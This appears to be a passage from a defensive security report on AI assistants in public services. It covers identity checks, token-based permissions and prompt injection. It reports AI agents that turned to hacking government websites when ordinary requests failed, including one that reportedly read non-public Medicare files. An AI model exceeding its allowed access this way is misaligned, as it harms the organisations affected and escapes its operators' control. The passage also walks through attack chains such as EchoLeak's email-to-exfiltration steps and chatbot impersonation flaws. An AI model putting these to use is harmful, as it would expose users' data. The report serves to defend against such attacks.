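The Instagram case was not isolated. At DEF CON 34, the 2026 hacker conference, Inti De Ceukelaire presented a series of attacks on companies' customer-service assistants. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), Intigriti's own write-up, reports that the work earned more than $50,000 in such rewards in a few weekends without automated scanning.

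Many chatbots offer to email a transcript of the conversation, and researchers have used this feature to send fraudulent messages. The attacker steers the conversation to include the text they want, then has the transcript sent to the victim. The email comes from the organisation's real support address, so checking the sender doesn't reveal the fraud. A message sent this way from a benefits agency could ask claimants to confirm their bank details on a fake page. The agency can avoid this by sending transcripts only to the signed-in person's address on file or, better, by letting that person download the transcript instead of emailing it.

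Some assistants also accept requests by email and look up the account that matches the sender. Sender addresses are easy to forge, and the researchers found ways to get a copy of the reply. Even where the mail system checked the sender, an assistant might act on a different address in the same message. Another variant used a genuine email from the victim. The attacker wrote to a victim who was on holiday, and the victim's automatic reply carried the attacker's subject line, which contained an instruction, to the assistant. Agencies would do best to answer emailed requests with a link to sign in.

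One-time codes also had weaknesses. One assistant limited the number of guesses but counted them against the email address as typed, so writing the same address slightly differently gave three more guesses. Where the limit held, researchers could switch to the company's automated phone line, which did not necessarily keep the same count. In one case they took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number. There are 10,000 possibilities, so at three guesses a call an attacker needs at most 3,334 calls, which a machine can make. The remedy is to count failed guesses against the account itself, across every channel. An assistant that reads a shared support mailbox can also leak any codes that arrive there.

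Adding a human approver did not always help. Some staff consoles displayed quoted text from an incoming email as if it were an earlier message from a colleague, so an attacker could forge a colleague's approval for a $4,200 refund. Researchers also built emails that showed a harmless request to the employee and different text to the assistant. Reviewers need to see the agency's own records of a request as well as the message thread.

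Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not say how many chatbots resisted, and Intigriti profits when companies pay for this kind of testing. The findings therefore show what is possible but not how common it is. The rewards are a fair sign that the companies took at least some of the flaws seriously.

### Signing in outside the chat

Nearly all of these attacks depend on an assistant that helps decide who someone is. A separate sign-in service can instead check identity and pass the result to the agency's software without involving the model. Britain's sign-in service is GOV.UK One Login. By January 2026 more than 13 million people had used it to reach over 120 services, according to the Government Digital Service's *Our approach to keeping GOV.UK One Login secure* (2026), and it now has more than 23 million users.

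One Login lets people replace the password and code with a passkey, which is a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The user's device or password manager keeps the private key, and One Login holds the other. To sign in, the user unlocks the device with a face, fingerprint or PIN. The device then uses the private key to answer a challenge from One Login, which checks the answer. One Login does not receive the face or fingerprint data.

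Passkeys make social engineering harder because the user has nothing to read out. A fraudster can talk someone into revealing a password or a six-digit code, but a passkey's private key never appears on the screen, and the device will not use it on a fake website. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in *Leave passwords in the past* (April 2026) that passkeys are at least as secure as the strongest password combined with two-step verification, and generally more secure. A year earlier, it had held back from endorsing them because of practical problems.

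More than 300,000 people switched to passkeys during One Login's trial, according to Biometric Update's *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*. They were just over 1% of its users, but passkeys made up nearly one in ten daily sign-ins, presumably because the people who switched sign in more often than most. Most of the public still use a password and code.

Official guidance, *Using a passkey to sign in to GOV.UK One Login*, explains that anyone whose passkey fails can still sign in with a password and security code. That is sensible, because people lose phones, but an attacker can choose the older method too. One Login asks for the password again before anyone adds or removes a passkey, and emails the user after a new one is set up. Asking again protects someone who walked away from an open laptop, but it does nothing against a thief who already has the password. In that case, the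 email may be the owner's only warning.

The guidance also advises against setting up a passkey on a shared device, since anyone who can unlock the device may be able to use it. One Login stores passkeys in a password manager, which can copy them to the owner's other devices. Singapore's Singpass ties each passkey to a single device, which leaves fewer copies to steal, but a user who loses the phone also loses the passkey.

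Signing in is also different from proving identity. A passkey shows that the person is the same account holder as last time. One Login establishes who that person is through a separate check, which can involve comparing a selfie with an identity document. The Diia user who blamed a fraudulent bank identity for loans in her name was describing a failure of that kind of check. A passkey would have protected the fraudsters' access just as it protects a legitimate user's.

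A single sign-in also increases the harm a thief can do with one stolen account. The Instagram attackers may have reached victims' linked Facebook and Threads accounts too. GDS says no central database links One Login users' information across government, so a thief could not copy everything from one place. But a thief who can sign in as the victim could still try one service after another. Services that hold sensitive records or pay out money therefore need to check the user's identity again themselves.

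### People who cannot use digital identity

An agency that requires passkeys and selfies will shut out some of the people who need it most. In October 2026, *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026) reported that Britain's digital identity regulator had found gaps in what providers offer people who cannot use face or fingerprint checks.

In government research on ScotAccount, Scotland's equivalent of One Login, 84% of more than 7,200 people reported no problems, according to Biometric Update's *Scotland’s digital ID app hits 1M accounts, adding passkeys*. Some of the others struggled to take an acceptable photograph of their documents. ScotAccount offers knowledge questions instead of a photo check, and in August it added a route through the passport office, partly for younger people without a financial history. Scotland has also looked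 at vouching, in which someone confirms the identity of a person without papers.

Some account recovery routes are easier to cheat than others. A fraudster with leaked data can answer knowledge questions, while an honest claimant may fail them by forgetting an old address. The security of vouching depends on how the agency checks the person who vouches. Recovery through staff must be about as strict as digital recovery, or fraudsters will ask for it instead. Staff can ring back on a number that was on file before the request, or ask to see documents in person. These checks take longer, but that is often acceptable for a change most people make once every few years.

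### Changing bank details, step by step

Suppose the claimant tells the assistant that they have moved to a new bank. The agency doesn't allow bank details to be changed in the chat, and it has set a seven-day wait. The table shows who decides at each step and what obstacles an impostor would face.

| Step | Who decides | What an impostor runs into |
|---|---|---|
| She mentions her new bank in the chat | The model, which only recognises the topic and replies with a link to the form | The model has no tool that changes bank details, so persuading it gains nothing |
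| She passes a fresh identity check | The sign-in service | They need her passkey, or her password and a code |
| She types in the new account number | She does, and ordinary software confirms that the claim is hers | Without her sign-in, they cannot reach her form |
| The software looks for warning signs | Fixed rules, such as new contact details in the past month or an account number that other claims already use | The case goes to staff |
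| The agency sends notices | Software, using the phone number, email and postal address on file before the change | She learns of the request and can cancel it |
| The agency waits seven days | A fixed rule, which only trained staff can shorten | Payments keep going to her old account |
| The new account takes over | The payment system, if nobody has objected | They have had to go unnoticed for a week |

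The model appears only in the first row. If someone manipulates it there, the worst result is a bad link, which the agency can prevent by having software insert the form's address.

A thief who has her unlocked phone is harder to stop. They may pass the fresh check, and the text and the email both arrive on that phone. The letter is the only notice that reaches her, so the wait has to be longer than a letter usually takes to arrive. Changing her phone number or address needs the same protections as changing her bank details. Otherwise the thief could change the contact details first, wait a month and then redirect the money, and every notice would go to the wrong place.

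The same protections can hurt an honest claimant. If she is leaving a violent partner who controls the old bank account, her payments keep going to him for seven days, and he learns from the letter what she is doing. Someone whose old account has closed may miss a payment. The agency needs staff who can shorten the wait and redirect the notices once they have confirmed a claimant's identity in a way an abusive partner could not imitate. They also need to work from the agency's records, because an assistant's summary of the conversation only repeats what somebody typed.

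An agency of this size can afford the staff for this. If 1% of its 2 million claimants change bank details in a given month, that is 20,000 changes. If one in twenty needs a person to handle it, and each case takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 333 hours a month, or two to three full-time employees.

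## Enforcing permissions in the systems behind the assistant

Signing in establishes who the claimant is, but something else must make sure that the assistant opens only her claim. A real permission check does this with ordinary code that compares the person asking with the record requested, so a persuasive story cannot change the result. A line in the system prompt telling the model to discuss only the signed-in user's claim is easier to add, and the model will usually comply. But that line is only part of the text the model reads, and a good enough story from the user can outweigh it.

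A rule in the prompt can also fail without an attacker. If a claimant mistypes one digit of her claim number, she may enter a stranger's, and the model cannot tell whose number it is.

The user's identity has to reach the API by a route that bypasses the model. Writing the signed-in user's claim number into the system prompt and instructing the model to copy it into every tool call is not enough, because anyone who can influence what the model writes can change the number in the call.

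### The confused deputy, step by step

Suppose the benefits assistant uses a service account that can read any claim, and its only protection is the system prompt.

1. A man signs in to the agency under his own name, and the sign-in service identifies him correctly.
2. He asks about his neighbour's claim and gives her claim number, which he has seen on a letter.
3. He says that she is ill and has asked him to help. The model accepts this and writes a tool call to read the claim with her number.
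4. The agency's software sends the call to the internal API, using the service account's credential.
5. The API checks the credential, finds that the service account may read any claim, and returns the neighbour's file. The model summarises it for him.

The API followed its rules when it allowed the request, because the assistant had permission to read the claim. The request contained nothing about the man, so no rule in the API could have stopped him.

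The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

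Websites have long had a simpler version of this fault. A customer views her invoice at a web address that ends in the invoice number, changes the last digit and sees someone else's invoice. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls this broken object-level authorisation and ranked it first in its 2023 list of API security risks. An assistant makes the fault easier to exploit, because the attacker can ask for the record instead of altering a web request. It can also expose APIs that outsiders could not reach before. An API written for caseworkers may never have checked whether a user was allowed to see a particular claim, since every caseworker could open all of them.

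Long random claim numbers make guessing harder, but they would not have stopped the neighbour, because the agency prints the number on its letters.

### Whose permissions the API checks

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* warns that risk rises when an agent has broad access to government systems or sensitive information without appropriate configuration. A service account that can read 2 million claims has that kind of access. The software can instead present a token issued for one signed-in user.

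OAuth, a widely used standard, lets one program access another on a person's behalf without knowing her password. An extension called token exchange, published in 2020, suits an assistant well. When the claimant signs in, she receives an access token for the chat service. When a question requires looking up her claim, the agency's software sends that token to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, along with proof of the software's own identity. The software requests a new token that works only at the claims API and only for reading.

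The new token contains the claimant's identity and can also name the assistant as the program acting for her. The authorisation server signs the token cryptographically, so changing the name inside it would make the signature invalid. The claims API checks that the signature is valid, that the token has not expired, that it grants permission to read, and that it is meant for this API. The API then uses the identity in the token to look up her claim. The token stays out of the text that the model reads and writes, so the model cannot alter or repeat it.

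Forwarding her original token to every system would be simpler but less secure, because each system would have to accept tokens meant for the chat service, and an attacker who controlled one could reuse her token at the others. Naming the assistant in the token also helps auditors, who otherwise could not tell from the logs whether she opened her claim on the website or the assistant opened it for her.

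Under this design, the man who asks about his neighbour's claim gets his own, whatever claim number the model writes. The table compares how many claims are accessible under each design.

| How the software reaches the claims API | Claims one manipulated session can reach | Claims ten such sessions can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Service account, limited to 20 claims a session | 20 | 200 |
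| Token for the signed-in claimant | 1 | 10 |

The token always identifies the signed-in user. It does not stop an impostor who has signed in as the victim, because the sign-in service issued the token for the victim's account.

Tokens for individual users are harder to introduce than a service account because many older government systems cannot read them. The agency can put a small program in front of these systems to check the claimant's token, look up her claim number and fetch only that claim. The service account still exists, and attackers can target the small program. But the program runs fixed code, so prompt injection cannot make it skip the token check.

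Some people have a good reason to open another person's claim, such as a daughter who manages her father's benefits, so the API needs a record of who may act for whom, maintained by staff. Casework assistants are harder to restrict, because an employee's own token may open tens of thousands of cases. The agency can issue a token that opens only the case the employee is working on, but that won't suit work that compares many cases.

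### Limiting each call

A typed parameter is an input that software accepts only in a set form, such as a date, a whole number or an option from a fixed list. The tool that reads a claim needs only the month of the payment, because the claimant's identity comes from the token. The software can reject anything that isn't a month in the past two years. A tool that accepts database queries written by the model is far more dangerous, because the model can request anything the credential can reach. Typed parameters do not replace the permission check, because another person's claim number also has the correct form.

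The API should enforce separate permissions for reading and writing. The API that changes bank details will then reject a read-only token, even if someone later connects it to the assistant by mistake. The read API's database account should also be unable to write. Otherwise a flaw in the API might let an attacker change records through a service meant only to display them.

Rate limits cap how many requests a user or program can make in a given time. About 400,000 messages a month to the benefits assistant require looking up a claim, or roughly 13,000 a day. If the agency capped the assistant at 40,000 claims a day, about three times the average, an attacker using a service account would need 50 days to copy all 2 million, which would give staff time to notice. That cap might also lock out claimants on the day after payments go out. The agency could instead send an alert at 40,000 and block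 requests at a higher number.

Tool connectors need the same checks. A connector is a program that offers functions to a model and carries out its calls, often through the Model Context Protocol, which Diia.AI uses. If a connector signs in to the claims system with one stored key, the system cannot tell users' requests apart, which recreates the confused deputy problem. The June 2025 version of the protocol's specification requires connectors that use its authorisation scheme to reject tokens issued for other services, and forbids them to pass a user's token on to another API. But the scheme is optional, so buyers cannot assume that a product that supports the protocol checks permissions.

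Connectors may also offer more functions than the task needs, so the agency should approve each function separately. Researchers at the security firm Tenet, in Expert Insights' *Canadian Province Deploys Claude To Scan 400 Million+ Lines Of Code*, advise organisations to check whether connected tools return untrusted data. Their advice followed work on hijacking AI coding tools, but a claims tool that returns employers' comments raises the same problem.

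### ServiceNow: an email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run helpdesks and other internal services. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found a flaw in it, CVE-2025-12420, that let an outsider who knew a user's email address act as that user. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* gives Costello's full account.

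ServiceNow's chatbot accepts messages from other programs through an API. Each program presents a secret to prove that it may connect. ServiceNow then links the sender to an account, and the chatbot acts with that account's permissions. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it used the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any customer with those connections active.

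The secret by itself gave no special access. The more serious fault was that the new connections linked a sender to an account by email address alone, with no password or second factor, so a sender who supplied an administrator's address could act as the administrator.

Costello thought impersonation alone posed little risk, partly because the replies went to a web address the attacker did not control. But the same API could also start AI agents, and ServiceNow had shipped an example agent that could create records in any database table. Posing as an administrator, Costello had the agent create a new account and give it administrator rights.

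The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked within the conversation, which the real administrator was not part of. Costello waited eight to ten seconds and, without seeing the question, sent a message telling the agent to proceed. Confirmation protects an account only if the request reaches its owner by a separate route, such as a prompt on a registered phone.

ServiceNow required an account from anyone using the API designed for outside AI agents, but that API put its requests into the same queue as the chatbot's API, which did not require one. Customers could not use the usual design tool to open the workflow that started the agents. Any active agent could run if the user had the right permissions, although many people believed that someone first had to deploy it to a chat channel.

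AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. According to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave patches to partners and to customers who host their own. It replaced the shared secrets and removed the example agent. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), became public on 12 January 2026. At that time there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The earliest fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

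Costello considers these fixes incomplete because customers may have built their own connections or agents with the same weaknesses. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when the software links accounts. This requires both changing the setting and having the linking script carry out the check. AppOmni also advises reviewing agents before launch and switching off unused ones.

AppOmni, which sells a product for securing ServiceNow's agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That claim is hard to verify, but the impersonation is not in dispute, as ServiceNow's own advisory describes it. The case also shows a limit of per-user permissions. The chatbot correctly acted with one user's permissions, but the software had identified that user by an email address that anyone could type.

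### Eurostar: checks that covered only the last message

On 22 December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners published its findings from testing the customer-service chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel rail operator. According to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, its tester, Ross Donald, found four flaws, all familiar from ordinary websites and APIs. Eurostar had designed sensible controls but did not consistently enforce them on the server.

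Chat software sends the model the earlier turns again with each new message. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reported that Eurostar's server properly checked only the latest message. A user could alter an earlier message and send it with a harmless new one, and the guardrail would not properly check the altered text. This could let the user extract the chatbot's instructions, steer its answers and run scripts in the chat window. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* also reports that the server did not verify conversation identifiers.

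Eurostar has fixed the flaws in its chatbot. It said that customer data was never at risk, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. The blogger mldangelo objected to calling the flaws vulnerabilities because the testers had not shown access to another user's data or any unauthorised action.

That is a fair criticism of the harm shown, but the same faults would matter more in an account assistant. If the benefits agency's server accepted the conversation history from the claimant's phone, an attacker could insert a false tool result, such as one reporting that an identity check had succeeded. If the server returned stored conversations by identifier without checking who owned them, one claimant could read another's. To prevent both, the server should keep the history itself, accept only the newest message from the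 phone, and check that the conversation belongs to the signed-in user.

According to Hackread, the testers had reported the flaws under Eurostar's published vulnerability disclosure policy, but Eurostar later accused them of blackmail. Agencies need staff who can recognise and respond to genuine reports.

### AI agents on government websites in 2026

An API without a permission check can go unnoticed for years if no web page links to it and its data seems too mundane to steal. In 2026, AI agents searching for such data tried to break into several government sites, and at least one succeeded.

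On 18 June, OpenAI's researchers had an internal model look up public spending on medicines, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). After several refusals, the model got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from Australia's health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

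The agent did not need to log in to the Services Australia site because its public section let the agent run its own commands on the server, according to an OpenAI email to Services Australia reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

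Australian agencies did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had found it by 12 August while reviewing past activity, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. The email went to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. Services minister Katy Gallagher said the agency had since closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

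A second case came to light soon afterwards. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Chris Minns, the premier of New South Wales, said an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics office. OpenAI told the state within 48 hours and credited new alarms that monitor its models during testing. It is unclear from Infobae's account what the agent read there.

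In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that three other government websites "may be impacted" and that nobody had confirmed access to them, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files*. Infobae reports at least four cases of access, including one involving Medicare.

Most of the other known attempts failed. Transluce, an American non-profit research lab, found traces of them in the public records of two web services that agents had used to relay their requests. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts on three data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None appears to have succeeded, though the records are incomplete. The agents were doing ordinary data retrieval and turned to hacking techniques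 when normal requests failed.

A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported two more failures in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that holds school statistics. One of them was an SQL injection, an input containing database code that a badly built site may run. The requests match a test question about school counsellors and bullying in four states. Agents also searched Canada's national archives for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and 13 of their 899 requests contained attack code. The researchers do not confidently attribute those requests to OpenAI.

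| Site | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics, Australia | 18 June | Agent read non-public files and wrote a test file |
| Crime statistics database, New South Wales | Premier's account, autumn | Agent gained access, extent unclear |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | No sign of success |
| Civil rights data, US Department of Education | 17 June | Attack failed |
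| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Attacks apparently failed |

OpenAI also acknowledged unexpected behaviour by its agents on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but found no evidence that they had accessed non-public information, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security saw no sign that any Canadian government system had been compromised.

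These cases are indirect evidence about unlisted interfaces, because the Medicare agent used a flaw in an interface that was already public, and Transluce did not measure how often agents find hidden ones. But on the Education Department's site, agents often guessed identifiers in numerical order to learn which stood for which school year. The same method could work on a claims API with consecutive numbers and no permission check. At 200,000 requests a day, agents could try 2 million claim numbers in ten days.

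Blocking AI companies' network addresses would not have been enough, since many requests came through a Portuguese web archive and a service that scans web pages for threats. The failed attacks also suggest that ordinary protections still work when they are in place. In Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), former officials pointed to ageing systems and contractors as likely ways into American government networks.

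Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Without the findings, other agencies cannot learn why monitoring missed the intrusion. They can still list every system that answers requests from the public internet, including old portals and suppliers' test sites, and shut down the ones nobody needs. The benefits agency's claims API should be on a private network and should still check the claimant's token, because an attacker who breaks into another system on that network could call the API directly.

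## How text written by strangers can steer the assistant

A permission check limits the assistant to the claimant's file, but other people may have written parts of that file. An employer's comment or a landlord's letter reaches the model alongside the agency's instructions and the claimant's question, and a sentence in that text can change what the assistant does. An attacker can do this without an account and without opening the chat.

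### One stream of text

A language model reads the system prompt, the question and the employer's comment as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give the operator's instructions more weight than anything in a document. This training makes the model more likely to follow the markers, but no other mechanism enforces them.

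Programmers often compare this weakness to SQL injection, the attack that AI agents tried on the US Department of Education's site. It works on sites that paste whatever a visitor types into a command for the database. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they send the database a command with a gap for, say, a surname, and send the surname separately. The command is fixed before the surname is added, so the database treats the surname only as text to look up, even if it consists entirely of code.

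In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two is dangerous because language models have nothing equivalent to the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands in a database. A model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in category for data. Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train models to ignore them or label untrusted text, but these methods all add a distinction that the model doesn't inherently make. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

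The blog post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by having the claims API check the claimant's own token, but they can't fix the model in the same way. David C therefore advises agencies to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to decide whether they could accept the result. If not, a language model may be the wrong choice. The post also warns buyers to be suspicious of any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

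This argument is about whether attacks can be ruled out, not how often they succeed. A parameterised query blocks the millionth SQL injection attempt as reliably as the first. A well-trained model may resist nearly every prompt injection, but its operator cannot know in advance which wording will get through.

### Where the text gets in

Early concerns about prompt injection mostly involved users typing malicious instructions into a chat window. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that instructions on a web page, hidden from readers, could steer Microsoft's Bing chatbot when a user had the page open. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program, and predicted harms including stolen data, emails that spread by making assistants forward them, and false summaries of other people's documents.

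Public bodies receive text from strangers at many points. The table again uses the benefits agency as its example, this time including the assistants its staff might use.

| Route | How hostile text enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The user types it, or clicks a link that fills in the message | A claimant follows a link from a fake advice site |
| Uploaded documents | It sits in the body, a comment, a hidden layer, the file's properties or an image | A forged tenancy agreement carries a line in white on white |
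| Form fields | Someone writes it in a free-text box | An employer's comment on a claim includes an instruction |
| Emails | The assistant reads a mailbox that anyone can write to | A stranger writes to the enquiries address |
| Web pages | The assistant opens a page, or an employee asks for a summary of one | A caseworker checks an employer's website |
| Search index | Someone alters a source that the search covers | A planted passage changes the advice on overpayments |

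The British government's guidance *AI Insights* warns particularly about images attached to emails, because the software that extracts their text may have weaker defences than the chat page. It also stresses that internal systems are exposed as well as public chatbots.

Links that fill in a chat message are already common. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button asked the user's assistant for a summary, but also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies wanted publicity rather than data, but if a government assistant remembered earlier conversations, a firm that charges people for help with benefit claims could use the same trick.

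The clearest public-sector cases come from courts. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on an employment claim worth about 842,500 reais. The court had found a hidden command in the opening petition, according to OAB-MT, the bar association of another Brazilian state. The OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) reports that the command was aimed at Galileu, the AI system that the labour courts use, and that the court fined two lawyers. In a similar case in Bahia, Galileu itself detected the hidden text, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

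A Connecticut court sanctioned a litigant for attempting prompt injection even though the court does not use AI (OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026)). People evidently plant injected text in case software reads it, so an agency may receive some before it has launched an AI tool. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026) no longer considers the risk hypothetical.

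Somebody noticed all of these attempts, and there is no count of those that went unnoticed. Lawyers are also unusually easy to punish because they sign what they file, but a benefit claimant may upload someone else's letter without knowing what is hidden in it.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

The best-documented attack chain affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches that person's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads. Only employees can use Copilot, but an outsider can email one of them text that a later search may pass to the model.

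Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, and named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw independently.

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like office guidance addressed to a person and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through. It covers many everyday subjects, which makes Copilot's search more likely to return it.
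2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a work question. The search returns the email along with internal files, and the software passes all of it to the model.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It selects the most sensitive information in the text it has been given and writes it into the web address of an image.
4. Copilot's output filter normally removes links to outside sites. This link uses a less common notation, which the filter does not recognise.
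5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It may contact only approved sites, but one of those is a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch any address it receives. The service passes the request, with the stolen information in it, to the attacker's server.

The employee did not have to click anything and saw at most a broken image. The email also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee could not tell from the answer where the problem came from. The chat history and anything Copilot had fetched for the conversation could leak. As far as Ravia knows, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented this.

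Aim reported the flaw in early 2025. Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside material. Microsoft also reportedly added options to limit how Copilot uses outside messages. These changes block the routes Aim found for getting data out, but the model can still mistake text in an email for an instruction. Microsoft (2025) said in July that its defence has several layers, including firmer system prompts, marking of untrusted text and detection tools.

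Reddy and Gujral overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they present it as the first time prompt injection became a practical way to take data from a working product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an emailed injection collected information from the inbox and hid it in a link. The victim had to click that link, a step EchoLeak made unnecessary. Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target.

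Each safeguard in the chain had a gap. The email filter missed an unfamiliar phrasing, the link filter missed an unfamiliar notation, and the list of approved sites included one that would forward a request anywhere. For the benefits assistant, the easiest place to be strict is where data leaves the system. A chat page that displayed no images would have broken the chain at step 5, however the attacker worded the email.

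### An experiment on municipal aid applications

EchoLeak shows that one attack could work, but not how often such attacks succeed or how much the defences hinder honest users. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) measured both on an assistant for council staff. Spain already has similar systems. For example, Red.es, a state body that runs digital programmes, uses AI to summarise and check the technical reports for a grant scheme before an officer validates them.

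The researchers used the rules of three real aid schemes from a partner municipality: a housing allowance for young people, a grant to help small businesses go digital, and emergency social aid. For each application, the assistant wrote a summary, extracted the data, decided where to send the file, and checked the requirements before proposing whether the applicant was eligible. An officer would then make the decision.

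The attacks had six goals: to get an ineligible applicant approved, mark missing requirements as met, falsify the summary, send the file to the wrong place, extract the council's internal rules, or insert fraudulent payment or contact details. The hostile text arrived by five routes: free text, form fields, the body of an attachment, hidden text or file properties, and table cells. The researchers wrote each combination in five styles, such as a blunt command or a message supposedly from an authority, which made 150 attacks. They ran every attack on four models under five defence conditions, for 3,000 trials. Another 1,000 runs used honest applications.

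Each test case began with an applicant who did not qualify, and the attacks never changed the official form fields. So the researchers could work out the right answer with fixed rules and see when an attack had led the assistant to a different one.

One defence, datamarking, inserts a marker between the words of untrusted text to remind the model throughout that the text comes from outside. A second separates untrusted text from the instructions within the prompt and tells the model which has priority. A third uses a guardrail to screen untrusted text before the model reads it. The last condition combined all three. The table gives percentages, and each figure for a single goal is based on 100 trials.

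| Result | No defence | Datamarking | Separated prompt | Guardrail | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File misrouted | 38 | 33 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Fraudulent payment or contact details inserted | 26 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Internal rules leaked | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Summary falsified | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Requirements falsely marked as met | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Ineligible applicant proposed for aid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
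| All attacks | 15.8 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Honest applications handled correctly | 80.5 | 59.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 59.0 |

The combined defence cut successful attacks from 15.8% to 2.3%, but correct handling of honest applications fell from 80.5% to 59.0%. Datamarking caused that loss, since the same drop appears when it is used alone, while the guardrail alone caused no drop. Markers between words apparently make ordinary text harder for these models to read. The scoring was strict, with one wrong checklist entry failing the whole application, but the undefended assistant still got something wrong in about one honest application in five.

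A council can compare the number of attacks that extra defences would stop with the number of errors they would add. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month and 100 of them carry attacks. About five attacks would succeed with the guardrail alone, and about two with all three defences. The extra defences would therefore stop about three more attacks but cause errors in roughly 2,100 more honest applications. Most councils would do better to use only the guardrail and spend the money saved on checking the results.

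The test has several limits. It used a fixed set of attacks, which nobody rewrote to get round a particular defence, as an adaptive attacker would. The assistant was a prototype that never handled a live case, the guardrail was simple, and all four models were light, inexpensive versions from DeepSeek, Qwen, Google and Mistral. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9% on the most resistant model to 15.1% on the weakest, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence.

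The documents were also simulated as plain text rather than real PDF files or scans, so the test provides little evidence about attacks on the software that reads those formats. Hidden text and file properties were the least effective route, at 4.7%, compared with 12.5% for visible free text. If that holds for real files, a scanner that looks only for invisible writing would miss the more effective attacks.

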